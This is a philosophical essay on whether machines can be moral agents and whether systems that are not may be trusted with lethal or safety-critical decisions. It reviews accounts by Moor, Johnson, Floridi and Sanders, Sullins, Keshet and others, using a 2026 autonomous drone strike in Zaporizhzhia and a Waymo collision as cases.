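# Can machines be full moral agents, and may they make lethal or safety-critical decisions if they are not?

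## What a moral agent is and what the dispute is about

A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. Ordinary adults are the usual example. The question of whether a machine could be one was at first mostly a puzzle for philosophers and curious engineers. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes how it became a practical question as self-regulating systems came into use in transport, health care, finance, law and the military. Some of those systems now make life-and-death decisions without a person approving each one.

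On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its onboard software then selected what to hit. The target was most likely a set of propane tanks, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, but the drone missed them and exploded nearby.

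The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators, who are all on one side of the war. They found no antennas for talking to an operator, but a drone without antennas could be following a preset route, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. The experts said its code showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published investigation does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. They may not have been the first such deaths caused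 by either side. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays a drone maker's claim that a Ukrainian unit once sent ten self-targeting quadcopters to the front and that they killed a couple of soldiers, though nobody has footage of the strikes.

Assuming the Zaporizhzhia account is right, the drone itself did wrong only if three conditions were met. It must have acted, as a person who throws a stone does and a falling stone does not. It must have been able to treat the people at the station as a reason not to strike, and to hold off because of them. And it must be the sort of thing that can answer for failing to hold off, so that blaming it is more than venting frustration. The press accounts describe a program that matched camera images against types of object, and they mention nothing in it that registered people as mattering. On that description, the drone caused three deaths but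 did no wrong, and whoever aimed it at the petrol station is to blame.

That verdict is easy to reach because people chose the petrol station. It gets harder as people make fewer of the choices and the machine's processing looks more like deliberation, and the verdict then depends largely on what the words mean.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that can act rather than merely behave. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that some philosophers hold minimal views, which require only behaviour directed at a goal or norm, so that bacteria and simple computer programs that learn from rewards both qualify. Moral agency also requires intentional action. On the most widely held theory of action, an event is an intentional action when the right mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. A two-year-old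 acts intentionally when she reaches for a biscuit because she wants it and thinks it is in the tin. Semler still does not count toddlers as moral agents, since they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

A moral patient is something that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, so the two statuses are different. Some ethical theories make agency a condition for moral consideration, but that requires an extra premise, which Behdadi and Munthe decline to assume.

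Semler collects definitions of "moral agent" from the literature and finds that philosophers use the term for things that are bound by moral duties, things that are open to praise and blame, things that handle moral matters competently, and things that answer to others for what they do. These features do not always go together. A surgeon who washes her hands only because an inspector is watching has a duty to wash them, and deserves blame if she doesn't, but she is not acting for a moral reason. A nurse who gives a drug out of concern for his patient is acting for a moral reason, and he deserves no blame if the drug causes harm because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle.

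Those two examples concern single acts by people who have all the capacities. A machine may have some of these capacities without the others. Behdadi and Munthe report that some philosophers think consciousness is necessary for moral responsibility but not for moral agency. If those philosophers are right, a machine without consciousness could act for moral reasons and still never be an appropriate target for blame. People may also say that a driverless car "must" stop at a red light, but they ordinarily mean that the company that built and runs it has a duty to make it stop. So a writer who says machines can be moral agents and one who says they can't may not be disagreeing. Behdadi and Munthe think this happens often enough that it is unclear which positions in the debate are incompatible.

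The definition at the start requires two of these things, acting for moral reasons and being responsible, and so does Semler's. A *full* moral agent has all the capacities for moral judgement and responsibility that a typical adult human has.

### Moor's four grades of machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor set out a scale that writers on the subject still use. The lowest level is the ethical impact agent, anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The consequences can also be bad, or turn bad. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, works well through the 1990s and starts confusing dates in 2000.

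An implicit ethical agent has some ethical consideration, usually safety, built into its design. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close, and a cash machine pays out the right amount and checks that the money is in the account. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue, and he also allows for built-in vice. A home computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit unethical agent.

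An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant facts in many different situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says that such a machine acts *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it. His examples are fictional: the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. (He does not think much of the laws. A robot under a strict duty to prevent harm might wander the world looking for harm to prevent, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.)

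A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things). Normal adult humans are the example, and Moor doubted that machines would become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is plainly an ethical impact agent. If its developers did train it to seek out propane tanks at petrol stations, it is arguably also an implicit unethical agent, like the spam-sending computer. It can be both, since Moor (2007) allows in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that one machine can fall under several grades and that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree.

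A more serious complaint, made in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016), is that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. This seems right about the watch, which does not act even on fairly generous accounts of action. Calling it an agent just means that it affects people. The complaint is less obviously right about explicit ethical agents, the grade that matters most today. Moor called that grade futuristic, but sixteen years later Semler grants that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, without concluding from this that they *have* those concepts. The scale has also entered legal debate, where Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether it is still useful to regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

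### What the two camps disagree about

Two views dominate the debate over full moral agency. The standard view is that a moral agent must have rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. On this view, good behaviour is only a sign of those capacities, so a machine could behave impeccably without being a moral agent.

On the functionalist view, moral agency requires only certain behaviour and responses, whatever inner states lie behind them. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, its clearest defenders in this debate, call this a "mind-less morality" and think machines could realistically meet its conditions.

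"Consciousness" has two meanings in this argument. A mental state is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you burn your hand. A state is *access* conscious if the rest of the mind can use its content, for example in memory and reasoning. Philosophers separate the two by imagining a creature that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing, so it has access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. In Semler's example, the creature touches a hot stove, screams and pulls its hand away, but feels no pain. She takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness, since something that cannot use its information to make choices cannot act for reasons. The dispute is over whether a moral agent also needs phenomenal consciousness.

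The other word, autonomy, means different things to engineers and philosophers. Engineers call a weapon or vehicle autonomous when it runs without direct human control. In this sense, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers call a person autonomous when she governs herself, meaning that she can weigh up her ends and act on her own judgement about them. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A trainee surgeon governs herself even when she works under the direct control of a senior colleague who is ready to take over. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew without any human control but, as far as anyone has reported, could not have questioned its mission. Behdadi and Munthe think the engineers' usage is so misleading that they replace the word with "independence" when they set out Floridi and Sanders's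 conditions.

Two senses of "decide" are easily confused here. Rzeczpospolita quotes the commander of Zaporizhzhia's air defence saying that the machines now make the decisions to strike. In the engineer's sense this is correct and alarming, but it does not follow that a machine decides as a pilot does. Anyone who infers the second sense from the first has assigned the drone a share of the blame without arguing for it.

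### Three questions that people run together

The question of *agency* is whether a machine can be a full moral agent. The question of *bias* is whether the criteria that exclude machines are good, or whether philosophers simply based them on human beings. The question of *delegation* is whether people may let a machine that is not a full moral agent make a decision without a person approving the particular case. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction between AI systems as objects, which people make and use, and AI systems as subjects, whose own conduct is the ethical concern. Delegation belongs to the first category and agency to the second.

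Whether a criterion for moral agency is biased is a separate question from where it came from, because a criterion can come from the human case and still be correct. Someone who had only ever seen birds fly might list both flapping and lift as conditions of flight, though only lift is necessary. Consciousness and free will could be necessary for moral agency, as lift is for flight, or incidental to it, as flapping is. The fact that adult humans have them (if they do) does not settle which. Functionalists object that the standard view sets its criteria too close to the adult human. This fairly describes where the criteria came from but does not show whether they are wrong.

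Deciding that machines are not full moral agents does not settle whether they may make safety-critical decisions. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and there was no safety operator in the vehicle. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car kept to the speed limit, how it responded to cues such as crossing guards and parked vehicles, and what it did after the crash. Hardly anyone thinks the car is a full moral agent, and none of these questions depends on whether it is. Evidence that it drives cautiously enough could justify leaving it on the road.

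According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross vehemently opposes using AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer. Both sides could agree that a drone is not a moral agent and still disagree about whether to launch it.

Showing that machines can be full moral agents would not settle whether they may make these decisions either, because being a moral agent does not give anyone authority over other people's business. People do not usually let other adults make their ethical decisions for them, although other adults are full moral agents. Moor imagines a robot that is perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. She would probably still prefer to decide for herself, and she would be justified. In his opposite example,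 a machine that falls well short of full agency hands out aid after a hurricane. Moor suspects that it might do this more competently and fairly than the people in charge did after Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, and he thinks that could be a good reason to use it.

The two questions are still related. Someone might hold that only a being that can act for moral reasons may decide to kill. If machines cannot act for moral reasons, it follows that they may not decide to kill. But the first premise is a claim about killing rather than about machines. It needs its own defence, and a person can reject it while accepting everything the standard view says about agency. Behdadi and Munthe take the separation further, proposing that philosophers stop asking which conditions make a machine a moral agent and ask instead how far people should include machines in practices such as assigning responsibility.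 That seems too quick if some of those practices, such as blame, only make sense when their target has certain capacities, because philosophers would then have to return to the old question to answer the new one.

Questions about agency, bias and delegation draw on different kinds of evidence. Conceptual argument bears mainly on agency. Comparison with animals, children and companies bears on bias, because it tests the criteria on candidates other than adult humans. Experiments on how people judge machines can expose a double standard, though a widespread intuition may still be correct. Functionalists treat tests of AI systems as direct evidence about agency, while defenders of the standard view treat them as only indirect evidence. For both, the tests bear on delegation, because competence matters there regardless of what produces it. Moral argument about killing, court cases and the record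 of systems in use also bear on delegation. The positions of states show which rules governments will accept, but not whether those rules are justified.

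## Arguments from the definition of agency

One way to settle whether machines can be moral agents is to define action carefully and then see whether anything a machine does fits the definition. Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the standard view, took this route in 2006. In Behdadi and Munthe's summary, she requires four things of a moral agent:

1. It causes a physical event with its body.
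2. It has beliefs, desires and other intentional states of its own, which together give it a reason to act.
3. Those states directly cause the event.
4. The event has some effect that matters morally.

Suppose a nurse sees that a patient is in pain, wants to relieve it, and presses the button on a morphine pump. Her belief and desire give her a reason to press it, and they cause her hand to move. Now suppose that a controller releases the morphine instead, whenever a sensor reading passes a set value. The controller moves a piston and the patient feels better, so there is still a bodily event with a morally important effect. Johnson would say that something inside the controller caused the piston to move, but that it could not have been a reason, because a machine has no beliefs or desires of its own. On her view, all behaviour can be explained by its causes, but only actions can also be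 explained by what the agent believed and wanted.

Deborah Johnson concluded that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She counted them as moral entities because, unlike stones, they have purposes that people built into them. Those purposes belong to the people, so she did not consider computers agents.

The definition excludes machines only if they have no beliefs or desires, and whether that is true depends on what a belief is. On one common account, a belief is a disposition. For example, a driver believes that a bridge is closed if she is disposed to take another route, to warn other drivers, and to be surprised when a car comes across. Behdadi and Munthe think that all the capacities in Johnson's account of rational action are dispositions of this sort. If so, stock-trading systems, clinical decision systems and the Go-playing program AlphaGo may already have them within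 their narrow domains. Johnson could answer that a disposition is not a belief unless it belongs to something with a mind, but then the case for excluding machines would rest on a theory of mind rather than on the definition of action.

### Purposes that came from a designer

Johnson also argues that computers will always be products of human decisions and institutions, however independently they come to behave, and that any purposes they have will come from their designers. This argument would apply even to a machine with every disposition a person has.

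Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, describes how Selmer Bringsjord demonstrated a similar point with PERI, a robot in his laboratory. PERI holds a globe. Dropping it represents doing something wrong, and holding on to it represents doing something right. PERI's program, which people wrote, determines which of these happens. Bringsjord could make the robot surprise its programmers by adding a random factor, but then that factor would determine the outcome, and PERI would still not have chosen anything.

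Sullins replies that people's beliefs, goals and desires also come from culture, education and brain chemistry, none of which they chose. Behdadi and Munthe quote the philosopher Thomas Powers, who says that parents supply a child's hardware and software through DNA and then give it instructions from outside by raising it. If a machine can't be an agent because its purposes came from other people, it seems that people can't be agents either.

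Johnson does suggest a difference, writing that human behaviour is not determined and that this somewhat mysterious fact makes accountability coherent. But the difference supports her argument only if human choices are undetermined without being random, since PERI shows that randomness does not help. Philosophers have long disputed whether any choice is like that, and it would be odd if nobody could be blamed for wrongdoing until they had settled the question.

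Programmers specify a program much less than it seems, so they differ less from parents, who influence a child without specifying her. Floridi and Sanders point out that teams write software, often from ready-made components of uncertain origin, that maintenance changes it over the years, and that some programs are generated by other programs. Often nobody ever had the intention that the finished system appears to carry out.

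It is also doubtful that being specified would matter. Imagine that a fertility clinic could choose an embryo's genes so precisely that the child was certain to grow up ambitious. At forty she is a surgeon, and she hides a fatal mistake to protect her career. Some philosophers think that a history like this reduces a person's responsibility, but many people would blame her, and with good reason, because she understood why hiding the mistake was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. She has this capacity now, whoever gave it to her. If it is what justifies blaming her, then whether a machine can be blamed depends on whether it has the same capacity, and we cannot tell that from the fact that someone built it. Behdadi and Munthe similarly think the most promising way to keep a relevant difference between people and advanced machines is to require moral competence, though they consider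 it an open question whether anyone can describe such a requirement convincingly.

Part of the designer argument still holds. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue that the designer of a program that changes its own programming remains responsible for what it does, however autonomous it becomes, because the constraints the designer set continue to shape how it changes. That is plausible, but the designer's responsibility doesn't rule out the program being a moral agent too. Parents who teach their son to steal share the blame for his later thefts, but the son is still a moral agent.

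### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think that the question "Is this an agent?" has no answer until someone says which features of the thing are under discussion. They call each feature an *observable*, a variable that can take certain stated values, and they call a set of observables a *level of abstraction*.

They illustrate the idea with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. A collector mentions that it has had one owner and has an anti-theft device. A tinkerer has noticed that the engine is not the original and the paint is new. An economist says that it holds its value but the spare parts are expensive. All three correctly describe the same thing, probably a car, but at different levels of abstraction. If a buyer joins in who cares about everything the collector and the tinkerer mentioned, her level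 is *lower* than theirs, or more concrete, because it includes their observables and more.

The standard view describes moral agents at a very low level, close to the details of an adult human being. Floridi and Sanders raise the level until the specifically human details drop out. They are left with three conditions for being an agent:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
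- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

"Autonomy" is used here in a weak engineering sense. A hospital thermostat that adjusts the heating in response to the patients' condition as well as the temperature is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it is not an agent. A more advanced thermostat that could also act unprompted and revise its own criteria for heating the ward would be an agent.

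Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil, even if it does not intend or understand anything. They describe two agents, H and W, at a hospital bedside. Both record the patient's condition, make decisions based on old and new information, and revise their procedures according to what has worked before. H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but nobody can tell which is which at this level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

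A moral agent's goodness is then measured with a *threshold function*, which takes the values of the observables and returns a number. People agree in advance on a tolerance. An agent is morally good if the number never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if any action makes the number exceed it. For an e-mail filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it misfiles, so if the tolerance is 2 per cent, a filter that reaches 3 per cent is morally evil.

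### A matchbox machine that is and is not an agent

The account is easiest to judge on a very simple machine. In 1961 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, described Menace, a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has one box for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it might have to move, and each box contains coloured beads, one colour for each legal move. To make a move, an operator opens the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and plays the move it stands for. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead it played from every box used in the game. If it draws, the operator puts each bead back and adds another of the same colour, and if it wins, three more.

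Suppose the box for the opening move starts with four beads each for the centre, a corner and a side, the only openings that differ. The chance that Menace opens in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. It opens there and wins, so the box now has seven centre beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47 per cent. In the next game it opens in a corner and loses. That leaves seven centre beads out of 14, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

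Floridi and Sanders say that whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches a series of games without seeing the boxes might see Menace lose 28 of its first 50 games and none of games 201 to 250. She will conclude that its way of choosing moves has changed. Someone who also sees the beads and the operator's instructions knows that the instructions were the same in game 250 as in game 1: take a bead at random, and adjust the boxes afterwards. The contents of the boxes changed, but they are part of the machine's state, and the rule for getting from one state to the next stayed the same.

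| | Games and results only | Beads and instructions as well |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive? | Yes, it answers the opponent's moves | Yes |
| Autonomous? | Yes, the same position can lead to different moves | Yes |
| Adaptable? | Yes, its way of playing changes over many games | No, the rule stays the same and only the beads change |
| An agent? | Yes | No |

To make Menace's behaviour open to moral judgement, Floridi and Sanders imagine that it supplies the moves in a commercial computer game, which would fail in the market if customers could keep beating it. They judge Menace by how many games it needs before it never loses again. If the tolerance is 200 games, a Menace that loses for the last time in game 150 is morally good, and one that loses for the last time in game 230 is morally evil. With a tolerance of 250, the slower machine would be good too. For an observer who can see the beads,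 it is neither good nor evil, because it is not an agent but a set of matchboxes that learns slowly. The same matchboxes can therefore be judged good, evil or neither, depending on the tolerance and on what the observer can see.

Floridi and Sanders accept that people set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement. People also use ethical judgement to choose what to measure, which in this example is how well a game sells. Someone must decide what is good and how much of it is enough before anything can be calculated.

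### Where the account runs into trouble

It is hard to believe that something could stop being a moral agent because somebody looked at its code. Floridi and Sanders reply that levels of abstraction are not all equally good. People can compare them by how informative and coherent they are and how much they explain, so it does not follow that "anything goes". They add that a level which hides the code is appropriate for most modern software, since its users cannot read the code. They defend the general method against its critics in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004).

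The level that includes the beads is still more informative and explains more, since it gives the exact probability of every move. It therefore looks like the better level on Floridi and Sanders's own criteria, and Menace is not an agent at that level. The point about hidden code also creates a further problem. If a program counts as an agent because its users cannot read its code, leaking the code would end its agency without changing what it does.

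The same reasoning also counts against human agency, however. Sullins observes that at a low enough level of abstraction, an observer sees only the mechanical workings of a human body and no agent. A neuroscientist who knew every law by which a brain rewires itself could say what the second observer said about Menace, that the laws never change and only the state does. If that would not show that people are not agents, then seeing the beads does not show that Menace is not one. But this only partly helps Floridi and Sanders, because it means that whether anything, including a person, is adaptable in their sense depends on how it is described. Whatever makes the surgeon in the earlier example a fit target for blame does not depend on the description in this way.

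The account also counts some odd things as moral agents. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure underneath vibrates in a way that could lead to cracks. Floridi and Sanders say that the paint is an agent at one level of abstraction. Its warning about a cracked bridge can save lives, so on their account it should be a moral agent as well. They accept a larger class of moral agents as a drawback of their theory, but point out that the class still has limits, since a magnetic knife strip is not an agent at any level. Limiting the class does not fix the problem with including the paint, which is that the paint cannot treat the danger to drivers as a reason for doing anything.

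Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. They distinguish being *accountable* for a harm, which means being its source, from being *responsible* for it, which means deserving praise or blame. Their example of accountability without responsibility is Oedipus, who did all he could to avoid killing his father and killed him anyway. The parallel is poor because Oedipus could answer for his actions and was excused in this case by his ignorance, while an e-mail filter can never answer for anything it does.

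They also suggest that people could censure artificial agents by repairing, disconnecting or deleting them, which would correspond to reprimanding, imprisoning or executing a human. But they acknowledge that re-engineering a program no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river. People can justify either measure without calling the program or the river a moral agent.

Behdadi and Munthe argue that people normally attribute the wrongness of an act to the moral agent who did it, who may then deserve blame. A definition that separates wrongdoing from the agent's blameworthiness rules out desert-based theories of responsibility before anyone has argued against them. Floridi and Sanders can still reply that what they describe deserves a name. When a system that adapts and acts unprompted does harm, calling the harm bad luck or a technical fault leaves something out. But if a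 moral agent must be able to be responsible for what it does, being a source of good and evil, as they describe, is not enough to make a system a moral agent.

### The argument from other minds

Floridi and Sanders also make an argument that does not depend on levels of abstraction. People cannot observe each other's minds, so they infer a colleague's beliefs and intentions from what she says and does, and they treat her as a moral agent on the same evidence. A definition like Johnson's makes moral agency depend on inner states that observers cannot reliably detect. Functionalists argue that if people can identify moral agents by their behaviour, then moral agency consists in that behaviour.

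Linda Johansson drew a more modest conclusion in 2010, proposing a rule for attributing moral agency rather than a new definition of it. According to Behdadi and Munthe, she accepts that a moral agent needs beliefs and desires and perhaps even consciousness, but proposes that people should treat anything that shows the usual signs of these states *as if* it had them.

The argument supports the rule better than it supports the definition. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash alone and be right to treat the child for it, but it doesn't follow that measles is a rash. If it were, a blood test could never show that her diagnosis was mistaken. People make similar mistakes about agents. A stranger on a bus may seem to be insulting the other passengers on purpose when he has a neurological condition that makes him shout. Functionalists can reply that the rest of his behaviour would be different,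 for example that he would apologise, and that a good definition would include this. But the apology matters because it is evidence that he didn't mean the insults, and meaning them is the kind of inner state that the definition was supposed to do without.

Even as a rule, the argument from behaviour to intentions is weaker for machines than for people. Someone who concludes that a stranger has intentions relies on his behaviour, but also on knowing that he has a brain like hers, that he grew up among people as she did, and that she has intentions when she behaves like that. A program trained on a vast amount of human writing will produce sentences that sound as if someone meant them, whether or not anyone did. The sentences are still evidence of intentions, but the program's training could also explain them, and the stranger's behaviour has no such alternative explanation.

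Behdadi and Munthe add an ethical reason for following the rule. They think it is better to wrongly count some things as moral agents than to wrongly exclude some. This caution makes sense for moral patients, because wrongly excluding one leaves a victim without protection. It is less obviously right for moral agents. If a hospital treats its dosing program as a wrongdoer, the program is not harmed, but the managers who bought it may escape some of the blame.

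### Sullins's three requirements

Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets stricter conditions for robots than they do. In his view, a robot is a moral agent, even if it is not a person, when it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional and it is in a position of responsibility, all judged at a reasonable level of abstraction.

Sullins counts a robot as autonomous as long as nobody else is directly controlling it. A remotely controlled Predator drone fails this requirement because its operators do the moral reasoning for it. A robot's behaviour is intentional if it is so complex that people are forced to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. And a robot is in a position of responsibility if people can only make sense of what it does by assuming that it has a duty to somebody. His example is a robot that cares for elderly patients and behaves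 as though it believed this was its duty, whether or not it really has that belief. In 2006 Sullins thought that nobody could yet build such a carer, although he also held that the modest robots of the time were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

The robot raises the same problem as Menace, because whether it is a moral agent seems to depend on who has to explain its behavior. Suppose it refuses to leave a frightened patient. The patient's daughter may only be able to explain this by saying that the robot thinks it ought to stay. Its programmer may know that a line of code keeps it in the room whenever the patient's pulse is above 100. The robot then seems to be a moral agent for the daughter but not for the programmer.

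Sullins has a better answer to this than Floridi and Sanders do, at least for complicated machines. Engineers who built a large neural network can inspect every number in it and still be unable to explain its behavior usefully except by what it was trying to achieve, so they don't need such explanations because of ignorance of the code. In such cases his requirements identify a real class of machines, those that even experts cannot understand without talking about intentions. This does not prove that the machines have intentions, but Sullins never claimed that it did, and he thinks the same proof is missing for human beings.

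### Keshet's argument about language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now the machines that sound most like moral agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they are not proper subjects of moral responsibility. The argument covers models built on the transformer, the design that most of them use, and it runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
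2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be capable of self-attributed action.
3. An agent that meets both conditions has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems meet neither condition, so they do not have free will of this kind.
5. It is therefore a mistake to hold them morally responsible.

Keshet explains commitment by comparing a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, and others can ask him to justify it or take it back.

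A state has *intrinsic* intentionality if it is about something for the one who has it, and *derived* intentionality if it is about something only because others interpret it that way. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Self-attributed action means regarding one's actions as one's own, as when someone recognises that she has broken a promise she made.

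Keshet uses a modest notion of free will, in which a free action is one that the agent performs for reasons and owns, even if it was fully determined in advance. A compatibilist, who thinks that free will and determinism can both be true, could accept this. The argument therefore depends on the claim that transformer-based systems lack the two capacities.

One of Keshet's reasons, which is also in the title, is that a language model's output varies between runs because of random selection. Keshet says that in such a selection the system does not evaluate the alternatives or commit itself to one. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure then picks one. The procedure may draw at random from the few most likely tokens or always take the most probable one, which engineers call greedy decoding.

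Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, as Bringsjord's robot had already shown, but a model that samples its words at random might still respond to reasons. Suppose a user asks a model whether to reveal a friend's secret, and it gives "no" a probability of 90 per cent. The user adds that the friend's life is in danger, and the probability of "no" falls to 20 per cent. If the model is sensitive to reasons at all, the sensitivity lies in this fall, which happens before sampling picks a word. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the fall remains. Keshet counts greedy decoding as a sampling method and thinks that a model using it is no more an agent than any other, so the randomness cannot be what stops a model from being an agent.

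Keshet needs the separate claim that the fall from 90 to 20 reflects statistical correlation and not a grasp of the danger as a reason. This may well be true. Responding differently when the facts differ is not enough for reasons-responsiveness, since a smoke alarm does that. But calling the process statistical does not show that such a grasp is missing. A neuroscientist might describe a judge's brain as a mass of cells that fire with various probabilities, and the judge could still be weighing the evidence. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next token of existing text, and says that sampling plays no part in it. That is true of the first stage, but developers now commonly go on to score answers that the model has produced and adjust it to favour the better ones. Keshet could reply that the scores still come from outside, but that repeats the designer argument.

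More persuasive evidence is that a language model may give one user the answer that people ought to keep their promises and another a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A barrister can also argue both sides of a case, but she usually has a view of her own and can state it outside court. If a model has no view that it would stand by, it lacks commitment in an ordinary sense. The claim that models lack such views is about their behaviour, so tests could show it to be false, and it might be true of some models but not others.

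Keshet's remaining support comes from older arguments that computers handle symbols without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle argued that following formal rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only with other symbols, as a model trained purely on text does. Many models now also process images and sound, but Keshet replies that they often go wrong by relying on the text and neglecting what is in the picture. These errors give reason to think that the models' words are poorly connected to the world, but not that they are unconnected, and engineers could improve the connection.

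Keshet stays neutral on what intrinsic intentionality physically is, so it is hard to know what would count as finding it in a machine. This difficulty shows in Keshet's reply to functionalists about the mind, who think a state is a belief because of the causal role it plays inside the system. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But these functionalists base their view on the processes between input and output. Against that view, Keshet says only that functional organisation is not enough without intrinsic meaning, which is what they deny.

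### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also conclude that current AI systems are not genuine agents, but are more open to the possibility that future systems could be. They distinguish three kinds of agency and think that today's systems don't meet the requirements for even the least demanding kind.

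*Basic agency* is the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and bacteria have it. Formosa and colleagues apply Floridi and Sanders's three conditions but read them more strictly, and so reach the opposite conclusion. They take adaptability to mean learning from continuing experience of the world, which a chatbot does not do if it relies on fixed training data. They also object that AI systems pursue objectives that people set in advance. Bacteria are an awkward example for this objection, since evolution set their goal of survival and they cannot adopt another. But bacteria keep themselves alive by what they do, so they have a stake in the outcome that a chatbot seems to lack.

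*Autonomous agency* is self-government, which is autonomy in the philosophical sense. It requires goals of one's own, the ability to reflect on and revise one's values, and a decent range of options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. The man makes a choice, but his options are too limited for him to govern his own life. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who have grown up under severe oppression, because training and feedback impose values that the systems cannot examine critically.

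The comparison improves on Johnson's designer argument because the objection is that the system is stuck with its values, not that it got them from someone else, as everyone does. It is less clear that the comparison puts machines outside moral agency altogether. People who grew up under oppression and never questioned what they were taught are still moral agents, though others may blame them less. Formosa and colleagues therefore need the stronger claim that AI systems cannot revise their values at all, which might not be true of later systems.

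They are more open to the possibility of machines having *moral agency*. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has deliberated about its duty to warn people, rather than because a designer wired the light to a temperature sensor. Such a toaster's abilities would be too limited for it to count as a moral agent. But a system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it could identify moral considerations and weigh competing principles across a wide range of new situations. They think the most promising design is a hybrid that combines explicit ethical principles with learning from examples. They admit that apparent deliberation in such a system could be sophisticated pattern matching, and that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject the idea.

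Formosa and colleagues think that a moral patient must be conscious, so such a system, if possible, would be a moral agent but not a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders had set aside agents of this kind because they thought such agents would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but cannot be affected by anything. An unconscious machine would be a more ordinary example, since people could damage it or switch it off like any other machine. On this view, they would not wrong it by doing so.

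### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking which practices machines should take part in, and the answer could differ between practices. A hospital might let a program explain its recommendations at a case conference, and have doctors correct it there, but never ask it to apologise to a family. Behdadi and Munthe suggest weighing the value of the machine's task, the harm it might do to others and the wider effects of working so closely with it. They suggest comparing very advanced machines to children, whom adults hold responsible for more and more as they grow up.

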